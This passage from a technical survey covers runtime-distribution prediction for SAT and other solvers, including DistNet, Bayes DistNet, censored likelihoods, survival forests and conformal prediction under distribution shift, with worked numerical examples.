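Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood

−Σ log p(t | θ(x))

where the sum covers every measured run, t is its runtime, x holds the features of its instance, and θ(x) is the network's output. Earlier methods first fitted parameters to each training instance and then trained a regression model to reproduce them. That approach penalizes errors in the parameters instead of poor predictions of the runtimes, and it needs enough runs per instance for a separate fit. DistNet treats each run as a training example, so a few runs per instance can suffice.

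Eggensperger and colleagues tested DistNet with ten-fold cross-validation within each dataset, which pairs one solver with one kind of problem. They compared its predictions for held-out instances with distributions fitted directly to those instances' own 100 runs. DistNet's lognormal predictions were nearly as good as the direct fits for the solver YalSAT on formulas that encode table-completion puzzles, scoring −0.75 against −0.78 (lower is better). The gap was wider for the solver Spear on graph-colouring formulas, at −0.47 against −0.93. If these scores are averages per run, as their size suggests, DistNet typically gave the measured runtimes in the Spear dataset about 63% of the density that the direct fit did. The better of two random forests did far worse on that dataset, scoring 0.26, although forests matched DistNet's lognormal predictions on two other datasets. On the YalSAT puzzles,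 DistNet trained with 16 runs per instance beat a forest trained with all 100, using almost 2,000 fewer hours of processor time.

### Bayes DistNet

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Tuero and Buro's Bayes DistNet instead has a normal distribution for each weight. To make a prediction, it draws a value for every weight and feeds the instance's features through the resulting network, which outputs a single runtime. It does this 16 times and fits the chosen type of distribution to the 16 runtimes. If there were only five draws, and they gave 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 seconds, the fitted lognormal would have a median of 100 seconds and a σ of 0.98, almost the same as the DistNet prediction above.

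Training adjusts the weight distributions to make the measured runs likely under the fitted runtime distribution, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. Each network drawn from the weight distributions outputs a single runtime, so all the spread in the prediction comes from the weights. This spread has to represent both the variation between seeds and the model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar instance, so we cannot tell from a wide prediction which of the two caused it.

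The Bayesian version helps most when data are scarce. Tuero and Buro compared the two networks on runs of Clasp, a SAT solver, on formulas that encode factoring problems. With one training run per instance and a lognormal distribution, Bayes DistNet had a negative log-likelihood of 0.46, compared with 1.24 for DistNet. With 16 runs, DistNet was slightly better, at −0.156 compared with −0.136 for Bayes DistNet.

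### The likelihood of a censored run

A run that finishes at time t contributes the density f(t) to the likelihood. A run stopped at time c contributes the probability of a runtime longer than c, which is the survival function S(c) = 1 − F(c), where F is the cumulative distribution. For independent runs the likelihood is therefore

L = Π f(tᵢ)^δᵢ · S(tᵢ)^(1 − δᵢ)

where δᵢ is 1 if run i finished and 0 if it reached the limit, and tᵢ is the time at which it ended either way. The formula assumes that the decision to stop a run depends on nothing that would predict its remaining time, which is true of a limit fixed in advance.

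The exponential distribution gives a simple example. Its density is λe^(−λt) and its survival function is e^(−λt), so with d finished runs

log L = d log λ − λ Σ tᵢ

Setting the derivative d/λ − Σ tᵢ to zero gives an estimated mean runtime 1/λ = (Σ tᵢ)/d, the total running time divided by the number of finished runs. Suppose three runs finish after 10, 20 and 30 seconds and two are still running at the 60-second limit. The total is 180 seconds, so the estimate is 180/3 = 60 seconds. Dropping the unfinished runs would give 20 seconds, and counting them as finished at the limit would give 36. If all five had reached the limit without finishing, the likelihood would keep rising as λ approached zero, so the estimated mean would be infinite.

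Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, in *Impact of censored sampling on the performance of restart strategies*, brought the censored likelihood to runtime prediction to gather training data faster, with some loss of precision. Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, used it to train networks that predict a normal distribution over log runtime, aiming to find fast parameter settings for a solver. They first compared ways of handling censored data on four mathematical test functions. On the Branin function with light censoring, the RMSE was 8.2 with the censored likelihood, 15.1 when they dropped the censored points and 24.6 when they treated those points as complete. With heavier censoring, dropping the points was sometimes as good or slightly better. On measured runtimes of a local-search SAT solver, the censored likelihood gave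 the lowest error and the best ranking of parameter settings. These comparisons did not measure calibration.

These networks have a problem similar to the infinite estimate in the exponential example. When all of a setting's runs are censored, the likelihood pushes predictions above the time limit but does not restrict how far. The members of an ensemble can then make very different predictions. To avoid relying on that variance, Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues trained a single network at each step of their search.

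### DistNet and Bayes DistNet under censoring

Tuero and Buro compared the two networks under censoring by training each with the censored likelihood on eight runs per instance. They set a single time limit for all instances so that a chosen share of the training runs exceeded it. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out factoring formulas (lower is better).

| Training runs censored | Lognormal: Bayes DistNet | Lognormal: DistNet | Inverse Gaussian: Bayes DistNet | Inverse Gaussian: DistNet |
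|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.112 | −0.135 | −0.110 | −0.001 |
| 20% | −0.095 | −0.103 | −0.078 | 0.087 |
| 40% | −0.087 | 0.058 | −0.055 | 0.167 |
| 60% | −0.037 | 0.395 | 0.059 | 0.227 |
| 80% | 0.285 | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.345 |

Bayes DistNet clearly led at 40% and 60%. At 80% it still led with the lognormal, but with the inverse Gaussian DistNet scored better by 0.027, which is less than the variation between repeated tests. When each network used its better distribution type, Bayes DistNet had the better score at 80%, with 0.285 against DistNet's 0.345. Its predicted distributions were also closer in shape to the measured ones with both types. On the study's other dataset, a planning program on route problems, Bayes DistNet led with both types at 80%, while DistNet with the inverse Gaussian was marginally ahead at 60%.

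Tuero and Buro also used a measure that comes closer to calibration, the share of each predicted distribution that lay outside the range from zero to 1.5 times the longest runtime observed on the instance. No runtime is negative, and a new run exceeds the longest of 100 earlier ones only about 1% of the time, so a calibrated prediction would have a share below 1% on average. At 80% censoring on the factoring formulas, the share was 16% for Bayes DistNet with the lognormal and 21% with the inverse Gaussian, compared with 36% and 25% for DistNet. Both networks therefore greatly overstated the chance of extremely long runs, even on instances from the training family.

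### Filling in the unfinished runs

Another approach replaces each censored runtime with an estimate, so that any ordinary regression model can use it. The method of Schmee and Hahn, from 1979, first fits a model to the finished runs. For each censored run it takes the model's normal prediction, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and cuts off everything below the limit κ. The mean of what remains is

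μ + σ φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (κ − μ)/σ

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The method records this value as the runtime, refits the model to all the data, and repeats.

Suppose the limit is 100 seconds, or 2 in log₁₀ seconds, and the model predicts a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The filled-in value is 2.40, or about 250 seconds. Every censored run with the same prediction gets this value, although the model's predicted distribution above the limit has a standard deviation of 0.30, or a factor of two in runtime. The refitted forest treats the filled-in values as measurements in every tree, so the trees give nearly the same predictions at those points and the forest's variance falls towards zero, making it lowest for the runs whose runtimes were never observed.

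*Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2013) prevents this by drawing different values from the truncated distribution for different trees, instead of using its mean. With three copies of the censored run in the example above, the trees would get the 25%, 50% and 75% points of the truncated distribution, which are about 144, 217 and 376 seconds. The method consistently gives low values to some trees and high values to others, because with independent draws the errors would partly cancel when a tree averaged many censored runs, and the trees would again disagree less.

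In tests by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, both the original imputation and the sampled version had much lower errors than dropping the censored runs or treating them as complete. The sampled version had the highest log-likelihood, which is consistent with it keeping the variance more realistic. However, it still draws values from the normal distribution the model predicts. If the true runtimes beyond the limit are far longer than that distribution allows, the sampled values will have the wrong spread.

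### Survival forests and the choice of a solver

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, offers models that use censored runs without filling them in. Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *Run2Survive*, trained one random survival forest for each solver in a collection. Each tree splits the instances so as to separate fast from slow ones. In the leaf that a new instance reaches, the tree calculates a cumulative hazard

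H(t) = Σ dⱼ / Yⱼ

where the sum covers the finishing times up to t, dⱼ is the number of runs that finished at the j-th of those times, and Yⱼ is the number still going just before it. The forest averages H over its trees, and the survival probability is S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

Suppose a leaf contains the five runs from the earlier example, three of which finished at 10, 20 and 30 seconds while two reached the 60-second limit. By 30 seconds, H rises to 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.78, so the estimated chance that a run lasts longer than that is 46%. The estimate stays at 46% until the limit. Unlike DistNet, the forest does not assume a type of distribution, but it has no basis for predicting how far past the limit a timed-out run would have continued.

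When a solver is being chosen, its chance of timing out may matter more than how long it would run past the limit. A common score, PAR10, counts a timeout as ten times the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds, solver A always takes 400, and solver B takes 100 with probability 85% and otherwise times out. If timeouts count as 1,000 seconds, B has the lower expected runtime, at 235 seconds. But B's expected PAR10 score is 1,585, against 400 for A, so A is better by that measure. Run2Survive can minimize expected runtime, expected PAR10, or the expected value of a penalty such as t^α, where t is the runtime as a fraction of the limit. A larger α makes the choice more cautious. At α = 2, B is still slightly better (0.159 against 0.160), while at α = 3, A is much better (0.064 against 0.151).

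Tornede and colleagues tested the method on 26 scenarios from ASlib, a library of recorded solver runs, in which 7% to 73.5% of the runs were censored. The method beat all five earlier selection methods on 8 scenarios when it minimized expected runtime, on 13 when it minimized expected PAR10, and on 12 when it tuned its penalty. The tuned version also beat the best single solver on all but one scenario. Caution helped only modestly, since the tuned version did better than the expected-runtime version in 11 scenarios and worse in 7. These figures measure the quality of the choices, and a survival forest can pick the right solver even if its probabilities are miscalibrated, as long as its errors do not change which solver comes first.

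In the same study, a conventional random forest had no better median result with Schmee and Hahn's imputation than with the time limit recorded as the runtime of unfinished runs, although earlier work had found that the imputation gave the lowest prediction error. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) uses a simpler method, in which a separate classifier for each solver predicts whether it will time out. The selector then ignores solvers predicted to time out, unless that would rule out all of them.

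### What can fail on a new family

DistNet, Bayes DistNet and Run2Survive were all tested on held-out instances from the same datasets or scenarios as their training data. Tuero and Buro came closest to testing distribution shift when they took a held-out factoring instance and shifted all its features by up to 8 standard deviations. DistNet's predicted distributions stayed narrow, while those of Bayes DistNet widened, which gave a warning of the shift. But the altered features belong to no real formula, so there were no true runtimes against which to check calibration.

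The sampled weights may not be the only cause of the wider predictions. DistNet's hidden units use tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, so its predictions level off when features become extreme. Bayes DistNet uses softplus, which has no upper limit. A fair test of the Bayesian method would use the same function in both networks. A real new family might also differ in only a few features, and the experiment does not show whether the predictions would widen in that case.

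Runtime distributions themselves also differ considerably between families. In the data of Eggensperger and colleagues, a statistical test rejected the exponential distribution for every factoring instance with Clasp, but for only 14% of graph-colouring instances with YalSAT. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) studied local-search solvers, which repeatedly change one variable in a complete assignment. After random sets of logically implied clauses were added to a formula, the solvers' runtimes closely followed a distribution that approaches the lognormal. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) did the same with a solver that learns a new clause from each contradiction. Its runtime distribution had several peaks, and a mixture of Weibull distributions described it best.

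A lognormal has only one peak, so it can badly fit runtimes that cluster around two values. If half of an instance's runs take about 1 second and half about 10,000, the fitted lognormal has a median of 100 seconds and puts 38% of its probability between 10 and 1,000 seconds, where no run ends. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) describes a system that predicts each instance's distribution type before predicting the parameters. This should help when a new family of instances mixes types seen in training, but not when its type is new.

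The tail of the runtime distribution can change even within one generator. Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, generated random constraint problems with 17 variables and increased the share p of forbidden value pairs. They ran a backtracking solver at least 10,000 times on each instance, with no time limit. At p of 0.07 or less the runtimes were heavy-tailed, while at 0.19 and 0.24 the tails fell exponentially. They explain this by the depth of the dead ends a solver must search before it can undo an early mistake. If the chance that a dead end is deeper than d falls as e^(−ad), and the time needed to search it grows as e^(bd), then the chance that the search takes longer than x is x^(−a/b), a power law. In the harder problems the depths no longer followed an exponential distribution, and nearly every run was long. A network trained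 only on these harder problems would have no heavy-tailed examples to learn from, although the same generator produces them at lower p.

Standard checks can miss such differences. Eggensperger and colleagues checked their distribution types with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions. Lorenz and Wörz warn that this test is nearly useless in the tails. If 1% of runs exceed an hour and the prediction is 0.1%, the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap at one hour is only 0.009. With 100 runs, the test rejects the prediction at the 1% level only if the largest gap is at least about 0.16.

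Censoring makes the tail even harder to check. For example, a lognormal runtime distribution might have a median of 10 seconds and a 10% chance of exceeding a 100-second limit. A second distribution might be identical up to the limit, but beyond it the probability of exceeding t seconds falls as t^(−0.5). Data censored at 100 seconds have the same likelihood under both, yet the chance that a run takes more than 10,000 seconds is about 1 in 17,000 under the first and 1 in 100 under the second. The choice between them therefore depends only on the assumed distribution type, and more data with the same limit would not correct a wrong choice. The error would matter for restart strategies, which use predicted distributions to decide when to stop a run and start again.

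A time limit can also remove hard instances from the data. Eggensperger and colleagues kept only instances that the solver always finished within the limit, which was 5,000 seconds for most datasets. If 1% of runs on an instance exceed the limit, the chance that all 100 seeds finish is 37%, and if 5% do, it is 0.6%. The selection therefore removed most of the instances with a noticeable share of very long runs, where a mean is most misleading. Tornede and colleagues kept censored runs for training but removed from the test data every instance that no solver had finished. In one scenario of handmade SAT formulas, that was 229 of 767 instances. Neither evaluation would cover a new family made up mostly of such instances, and running the solvers on it with the old time limit would yield little more than lower bounds on runtime.

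## Conformal intervals and what a shift does to their coverage

Forests, Gaussian processes and neural networks can all predict runtime distributions that are too wide or too narrow. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the predictor's past errors, and its coverage guarantee applies when new instances come from the same source as those used to measure the errors. The guarantee does not hold on a new instance family. Several methods can restore it, but each needs some information about the new family. Without that information, they produce infinitely wide intervals or miss their target coverage.

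### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version sets aside some solved instances for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the algorithm, which for runtimes has four steps:

1. Fit any predictor f of log₁₀ runtime to a training set.
2. Run the solver on n other instances and record the absolute error |y − f(x)| of each prediction.
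3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the allowed share of misses.
4. For a new instance x, give the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 19 calibration errors and a 90% target, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.6, every interval extends by a factor of about four in each direction. A prediction of 100 seconds, or 2 on the log scale, becomes 1.4 to 2.6, which is about 25 to 398 seconds. A finite interval needs at least nine errors for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target, because with fewer, k would exceed n.

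The coverage theorem is

P(Y is in the interval for X) ≥ 1 − α

and it requires the calibration instances and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one generator satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among itself and the 19 calibration errors. The interval contains the true runtime if the new error is no larger than the 18th calibration error, which has probability 18/20. If ties never occur, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The predictor can be poor and the runtimes can follow any distribution, although a poor predictor gives wide intervals.

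Step 2 can use other scores, such as each error divided by the predictor's own standard deviation. This makes the intervals wider where the predictor is less certain and corrects overconfidence that is similar everywhere. The Gaussian process that Hutter and colleagues fitted to random TSP instances had errors about ten times as large as its score implied. If its scaled errors were roughly normal, q would be about 16 instead of 1.6, and the intervals would have the right width on average.

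### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new instances. A calibration set of 19 errors has an 8% chance of producing intervals that cover less than 80% of new instances. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is 6.5 percentage points with 19 errors and about 2 points with 199.

Repeated runs do not count as extra instances. If an analyst runs a solver with 100 seeds on each of 20 formulas, the 2,000 errors are not exchangeable with the error on a new formula, because errors on the same formula resemble each other. Using one randomly chosen run per formula avoids the problem.

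Like calibration, coverage can hold for a mixture of families without holding for each family. Suppose 80% of the instances are random 3-SAT formulas and 20% are industrial ones. If the intervals cover 97% of the random formulas and 62% of the industrial ones, overall coverage equals the nominal 90%. If the user later solves only industrial formulas, coverage falls to 62%.

Coverage can be much lower on an unfamiliar family. Suppose the calibration errors are normal around zero, so that q = 0.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.36. If runtimes in a new family are typically ten times longer than predicted, with the same scatter, the intervals cover only 14% of them. Adding calibration instances from the old families would make the estimate of q more precise but leave this coverage almost unchanged.

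### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured a smaller loss of coverage. They used 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, fitted a linear model to a quarter of them and calibrated it on another quarter. Across 5,000 random splits, 90% intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases. When the test set favoured certain values of two input variables, coverage fell to 82.2%.

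Their repair gives more weight to calibration cases that are common in the new population. The weight of a case is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where the two densities describe how often inputs like x occur in the new and old populations. The method divides each weight by the total, including the weight w(x) of the new case itself. It places the new case's share at an infinite error, because its error is unknown, and takes q as the point where the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

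For example, if all 19 calibration instances have weight 1, the interval for a new instance with weight 1 uses the 18th smallest error, as before. If the new instance has weight 2, its share of the total weight is 2/21, or 9.5%, and the interval must use the largest error. At weight 3, its share is 3/22, or 13.6%, which exceeds the allowed 10%, so the interval is infinite.

With the true weights, coverage in the wing experiment returned to 90.8%, but it varied more between splits. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues calculate as (Σw)²/Σw². If 90 of 100 calibration instances have weight 0.1 and the other ten have weight 9.1, the effective sample size is only about 12.

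The method assumes covariate shift, in which the relation between features and runtime stays the same. It also requires the old population to include every kind of instance that occurs in the new one. If the families do not overlap, the ratio is zero for every calibration instance and infinite for the new one, so the only valid interval is unbounded. In practice the ratio is unknown, but a user can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old instances from new ones. This requires the features of many new instances but no solver runs on them.

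Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, compared true and estimated weights on learned solvers of partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature changes over space and time. A learned solver is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current one. They trained these networks on simulated data with 48 grid points, calibrated them on 5,000 trajectories at the starting time and tested them on 1,000 others at later times. A prediction counted as covered only if the true value lay inside the band at every grid point.

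The table gives results for their hardest setting, an unstable equation whose solutions grow rougher over time. The target coverage was 90%. The Gaussian weights require estimating only a mean and covariance, because the states of a linear equation stay normally distributed if they start that way.

| Time step | Standard: coverage | Classifier weights: coverage | Gaussian weights: coverage | Gaussian weights: infinite bands |
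|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 92% | 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 86% | 99% | 76% |
| 15 | 67% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 6% | 47% | 100% | 100% |

The classifier weights delayed the collapse in coverage but did not prevent it. They never produced an infinite band, so users would have had no warning that the guarantee had failed. The Gaussian weights maintained coverage, but from step 15 onwards they did so only by producing infinite bands. With an infinite band, users can at least see that the calibration data are no help. In a setting where the solutions shrank over time, standard coverage rose from 91% to 98%, so a shift can also make intervals needlessly wide.

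Even the Gaussian weights depend on the equation being linear. When Stiller and colleagues added a strong cubic term, coverage fell to about 50% in one setting. There is no comparable formula for the distribution of solver instances, so the weights for runtime prediction would usually have to come from a classifier.

Finer descriptions of the data make overlap harder to achieve. Stiller and colleagues prove this for a simple equation in which every value drifts upwards at a constant rate c, starting from independent random values at p grid points. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Swapping a calibration case from time t₁ with a test case from time t₂ changes the distribution of the whole dataset by

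2Φ(√(2pc²) |t₁ − t₂| / 2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With c = 1 and times 0.5 apart, the distance is 0.52 for 4 grid points and 0.99 for 48. Stiller and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating only the region of interest, such as a few depths in a lake, unless the whole grid matters.

The 138 SAT features of Hutter and colleagues may also separate two formula families completely, leaving no overlap to reweight. The families would overlap more on a few coarse features, but formulas with the same coarse features may have different runtimes in the two families. The shift would then no longer be a covariate shift, and even exact weights would not guarantee coverage.

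### Separate calibration for each family

If the calibration data include several known families, each can have its own list of errors and its own q. In the earlier example, industrial formulas would get wider intervals than random ones, and both would have 90% coverage whatever their proportions. Each family needs at least nine calibration instances for a 90% target. A family with no calibration instances has no q of its own, and using another family's q doesn't guarantee coverage.

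In *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to program runtimes on small computers and other devices outside data centres. They timed 249 benchmark programs on 24 devices, from a microcontroller to desktop machines, with up to three other programs running at the same time. Interference from these programs slowed some runs by a factor of up to 20. Their system, Pitot, treats the runtimes as a table of programs and platforms with many missing entries. It predicts each log runtime from the program's difficulty, the platform's speed, how well the two suit each other, and the interference.

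Pitot gives an upper bound on a program's runtime, a time budget that should be enough with a chosen probability. It trains a model to predict several quantiles of the runtime, corrects each with conformal prediction, and keeps the one that gives the tightest bounds. Runtimes are less predictable when more programs run together, so Pitot calibrates separately for each number of interfering programs. The bounds therefore stay valid if heavily loaded devices become more common, provided that nothing else changes.

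Huang and colleagues evaluated the bounds by their average excess over the measured runtime. Pitot's bounds were on average 44% tighter than those of the next best method, and up to 58% tighter. This comparison measures sharpness and relies on the theorem for coverage. The theorem assumes that every program and device already appears in the data, and the same program with different input counts as a new program. Pitot can therefore fill in a missing combination of a known program and a known device, but it has no coverage guarantee for a program it has never timed.

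A database answers a query by following a plan, which specifies the order and method for combining tables. A learned query optimizer chooses the plan using a model trained on earlier ones. In *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025) put conformal intervals around the predicted execution times of plans from three such optimizers (Balsa, Lero and RTOS). Their score is the absolute difference between measured and predicted time. They calibrate either on all plans together or separately for each pattern, meaning an operation and the operations that feed into it.

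One experiment on the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), 113 queries about a film database, used 33 queries for training and repeatedly split the other 80 at random between calibration and testing. Coverage clustered around the 90% target or above it. But for Balsa's three most common patterns, the intervals extended about 3 seconds either side of the prediction, so the interval for a plan predicted to take 100 milliseconds ran from zero to about 3.1 seconds. A score based on log time would make the interval's width proportional to the predicted time.

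Such wide bounds can still help detect slow plans. Liu and colleagues checked Balsa's plans against a 2-second limit as Balsa constructed them, and flagged ten queries. PostgreSQL, a conventional database system, produced faster plans for seven of these, saving 22% in total on those seven. Balsa's plans were better for the other three, so the saving over all ten was smaller.

### Intervals for a bounded shift

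Another approach assumes a limit on the size of the shift and widens every interval to allow for the worst case. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use it to monitor running systems such as robots, which is what "runtime verification" means there. Their formula covers several measures of distance between the old and new distributions. For total variation distance it has a simple form. If the distance between the old and new distributions of errors is at most ε, then k becomes

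(n + 1)(1 − α + ε), rounded up

With 99 calibration errors, a 90% target and ε = 0.05, the method takes the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If ε is at least α, k exceeds n and the interval is infinite. The method can therefore give a finite 90% interval only for shifts smaller than 0.1. In the earlier example of runtimes ten times longer than predicted, coverage fell by 76 percentage points, so the distance was at least 0.76, which is too large for a finite interval.

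The limit, ε, is difficult to set. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* that it is often not known exactly in advance and serves as a parameter for making the method more cautious.

Liu and colleagues tested the robust method on two changes of database workload, from JOB to CEB and from JOB to JOB-light, using 300 calibration plans from JOB in each case. CEB contains large queries built from handwritten templates, while JOB-light contains simpler synthetic queries.

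| Optimizer and new workload | Target | Standard coverage | Estimated distance | ε used | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balsa, JOB to CEB | 80% | about 62% | 0.074 | 0.08 | about 80% |
| RTOS, JOB to JOB-light | 55% | about 20% | 0.249 | 0.25 | about 55% |

The robust intervals reached their targets, but the estimated distances are too small to explain the coverage losses that the intervals were meant to repair. Coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new errors. It fell by about 0.18 for Balsa and 0.35 for RTOS, so the true distances were at least that large. Liu and colleagues estimated the distances from smoothed densities, and smoothing can hide differences. With an ε of at least 0.18, the Balsa intervals would have needed the 295th of the 300 sorted errors, whereas an ε of 0.08 gives the 265th. The theorem therefore did not guarantee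 the good coverage in these two tests.

Estimating the distance also required measured execution times from the new workload. Those times could have served directly as calibration data, with no need to assume a limit on the shift.

### Adjusting after each outcome

Online methods start with the old intervals and correct them as results arrive. A well-known rule, due to Gibbs and Candès, changes the working error rate a after every prediction:

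a ← a + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last interval failed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the long-run share of misses approaches 10% even if the instances change.

This guarantee applies to average coverage over time. In a sequence of 1,000 runs with 100 misses, all the misses could fall on the first 100 instances of a new family. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, explains that a method can guarantee coverage of every outcome in an arbitrary sequence only if it predicts essentially the whole range of possible values.

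Average coverage also has a cost in width. Srinivas scales the outcomes to lie between 0 and 1 and compares an algorithm with the best fixed interval that someone could have chosen after seeing all T outcomes. The algorithm keeps its current interval until that interval has missed too many past outcomes. It then finds the shortest interval that would have done well enough and enlarges it by a factor μ. Its intervals are at most about μ times as wide as the best fixed one, and its number of misses is at most of order

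(log(1/m) / log μ)(αT + 1)

where m is the smallest width that matters. With m = 0.001 and μ = 10, the ratio of logarithms is 3, so the bound is about three times the intended number of misses, up to a constant factor. Srinivas proves that essentially no algorithm can do better on arbitrary sequences. On exchangeable ones, an algorithm can match the width of the best fixed interval with almost no extra misses, but no single algorithm achieves the best results in both situations.

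Stiller and colleagues tested a refined version of the Gibbs–Candès rule on their unstable equation. At each step they calibrated on the latest known state and predicted the next one. By the twentieth step, the refined rule covered 32% of outcomes, while standard calibration on the same recent data covered 59%. The Gaussian weights covered 93%, but gave infinite bands in 12% of cases. They attribute the refined rule's poor result to the short sequence, since such methods usually have thousands of steps to adapt.

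Feedback on a predicted runtime comes from running the computation. The run can stop early if it passes the upper end of the predicted interval, because the prediction is already known to be a miss. If a prediction replaces the computation altogether, there is no feedback and the intervals cannot adjust.

### Lower bounds from censored runs

Time limits interfere with calibration because the error of an unfinished run is unknown. If that error could be arbitrarily large, an upper bound has to treat it as infinite. With 19 calibration runs and a 90% coverage target, the bound depends on the 18th smallest error, so two unfinished runs are enough to make the bound infinite.

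A lower bound on runtime is still possible. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) constructs one for data where the censoring time of every case is known, as it is when an experimenter sets the time limits. The simplest method treats the recorded time, which is the smaller of the runtime and the limit, as the outcome. The true runtime is never shorter than the recorded time, so any valid lower bound on the recorded time also holds for the true runtime.

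Suppose the 19 calibration scores measure how far each recorded log runtime fell below its prediction. If the 18th smallest score is 0.5, a prediction of 100 seconds gives a lower bound of 32 seconds. At least 90% of such bounds will be correct on exchangeable instances, even if many calibration runs never finished.

This method gives bounds that are lower than necessary when some runs had short time limits. If half the runs stopped at 10 seconds and the others at one hour, the runs with the 10-second limit inflate the scores, which lowers the bounds. Candès, Lei and Ren therefore calibrate only on cases with late censoring times, where the recorded times are closer to the true ones. This selection can create a distribution shift, for example if the experimenter gave larger formulas longer limits, so Candès, Lei and Ren correct for it with likelihood-ratio weights. Coverage is approximately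 right if the user has a good estimate of either the censoring mechanism or the distribution of true times. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) makes the cutoff for late censoring adaptive, which can give higher and more informative bounds.

In solver experiments the censoring mechanism is usually known exactly, because the experimenter chose the time limits. If every run had the same limit, selecting calibration runs by limit changes nothing and the simple method is enough. The weights correct only for this selection, so if a new instance family runs much faster than predicted, its runtimes will often fall below the lower bounds.

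## What the score of a satisfiability classifier measures

A satisfiability classifier's score is meant to be the probability that a formula is satisfiable, but what it measures depends on the classifier and its training formulas. A random forest's score summarizes statistical regularities in one family of formulas. In NeuroSAT, a neural network built by Selsam and colleagues, the score mostly reflects whether the network has found a satisfying assignment, so a high score often comes with a checkable solution. A low score means little more than that the network has not found one.

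### Cheap features at the phase transition

Random 3-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable as the number of clauses per variable increases. This phase transition happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where half the formulas are satisfiable. Formulas at this ratio are also the hardest for solvers, and counting their clauses and variables does not help predict whether they are satisfiable.

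Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, generated 1,000 such formulas for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. Their solver took a median of 10 hours on the 600-variable formulas. They computed 61 features of each formula, excluding any that came from short solver runs, because a short run can solve a small formula outright. A forest of 99 trees then classified each formula by majority vote. Its median accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% across sizes and did not fall as the formulas grew.

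Xu and colleagues used the share of trees that predicted "satisfiable" as the confidence. This share can differ from the probability that a formula is satisfiable. If 70% of the formulas with certain feature values are satisfiable and every tree has learned this, all 99 trees predict "satisfiable" and the share is 100%. The forest was almost always right when the share was close to 0% or 100%, and its accuracy dropped towards 50% when the trees were evenly split. The share therefore distinguished safe predictions from risky ones, but the paper shows how it relates to accuracy only in bar charts and reports no calibration error.

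Two features were nearly as good as all 61. The first comes from relaxing the formula into an easy linear optimization problem, where each variable can take any value between 0 and 1. It measures how much the variables differ in their distance from the nearest whole number. The second is the average imbalance between a variable's plain and negated occurrences. A single decision tree, trained only on 100-variable formulas, combined the two features into three rules.

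| Distances from whole numbers | Plain and negated occurrences | Prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary more than average | Any | Satisfiable | 60–70% |
| Vary less than average | Unbalanced | Satisfiable | About 50% |
| Vary less than average | Roughly balanced | Unsatisfiable | 70–80% |

The ranges in the last column cover all 21 sizes. Confidences of 65%, 50% and 75% for the three rules would have stayed within about 5 points of the observed frequencies from 100 variables to 600. That is good calibration under a change of size, but Xu and colleagues helped the tree by rescaling the features for each new size to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using other formulas of that size. This requires no solved formulas, but it requires a batch known to come from the same generator.

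### Learning from the formula itself

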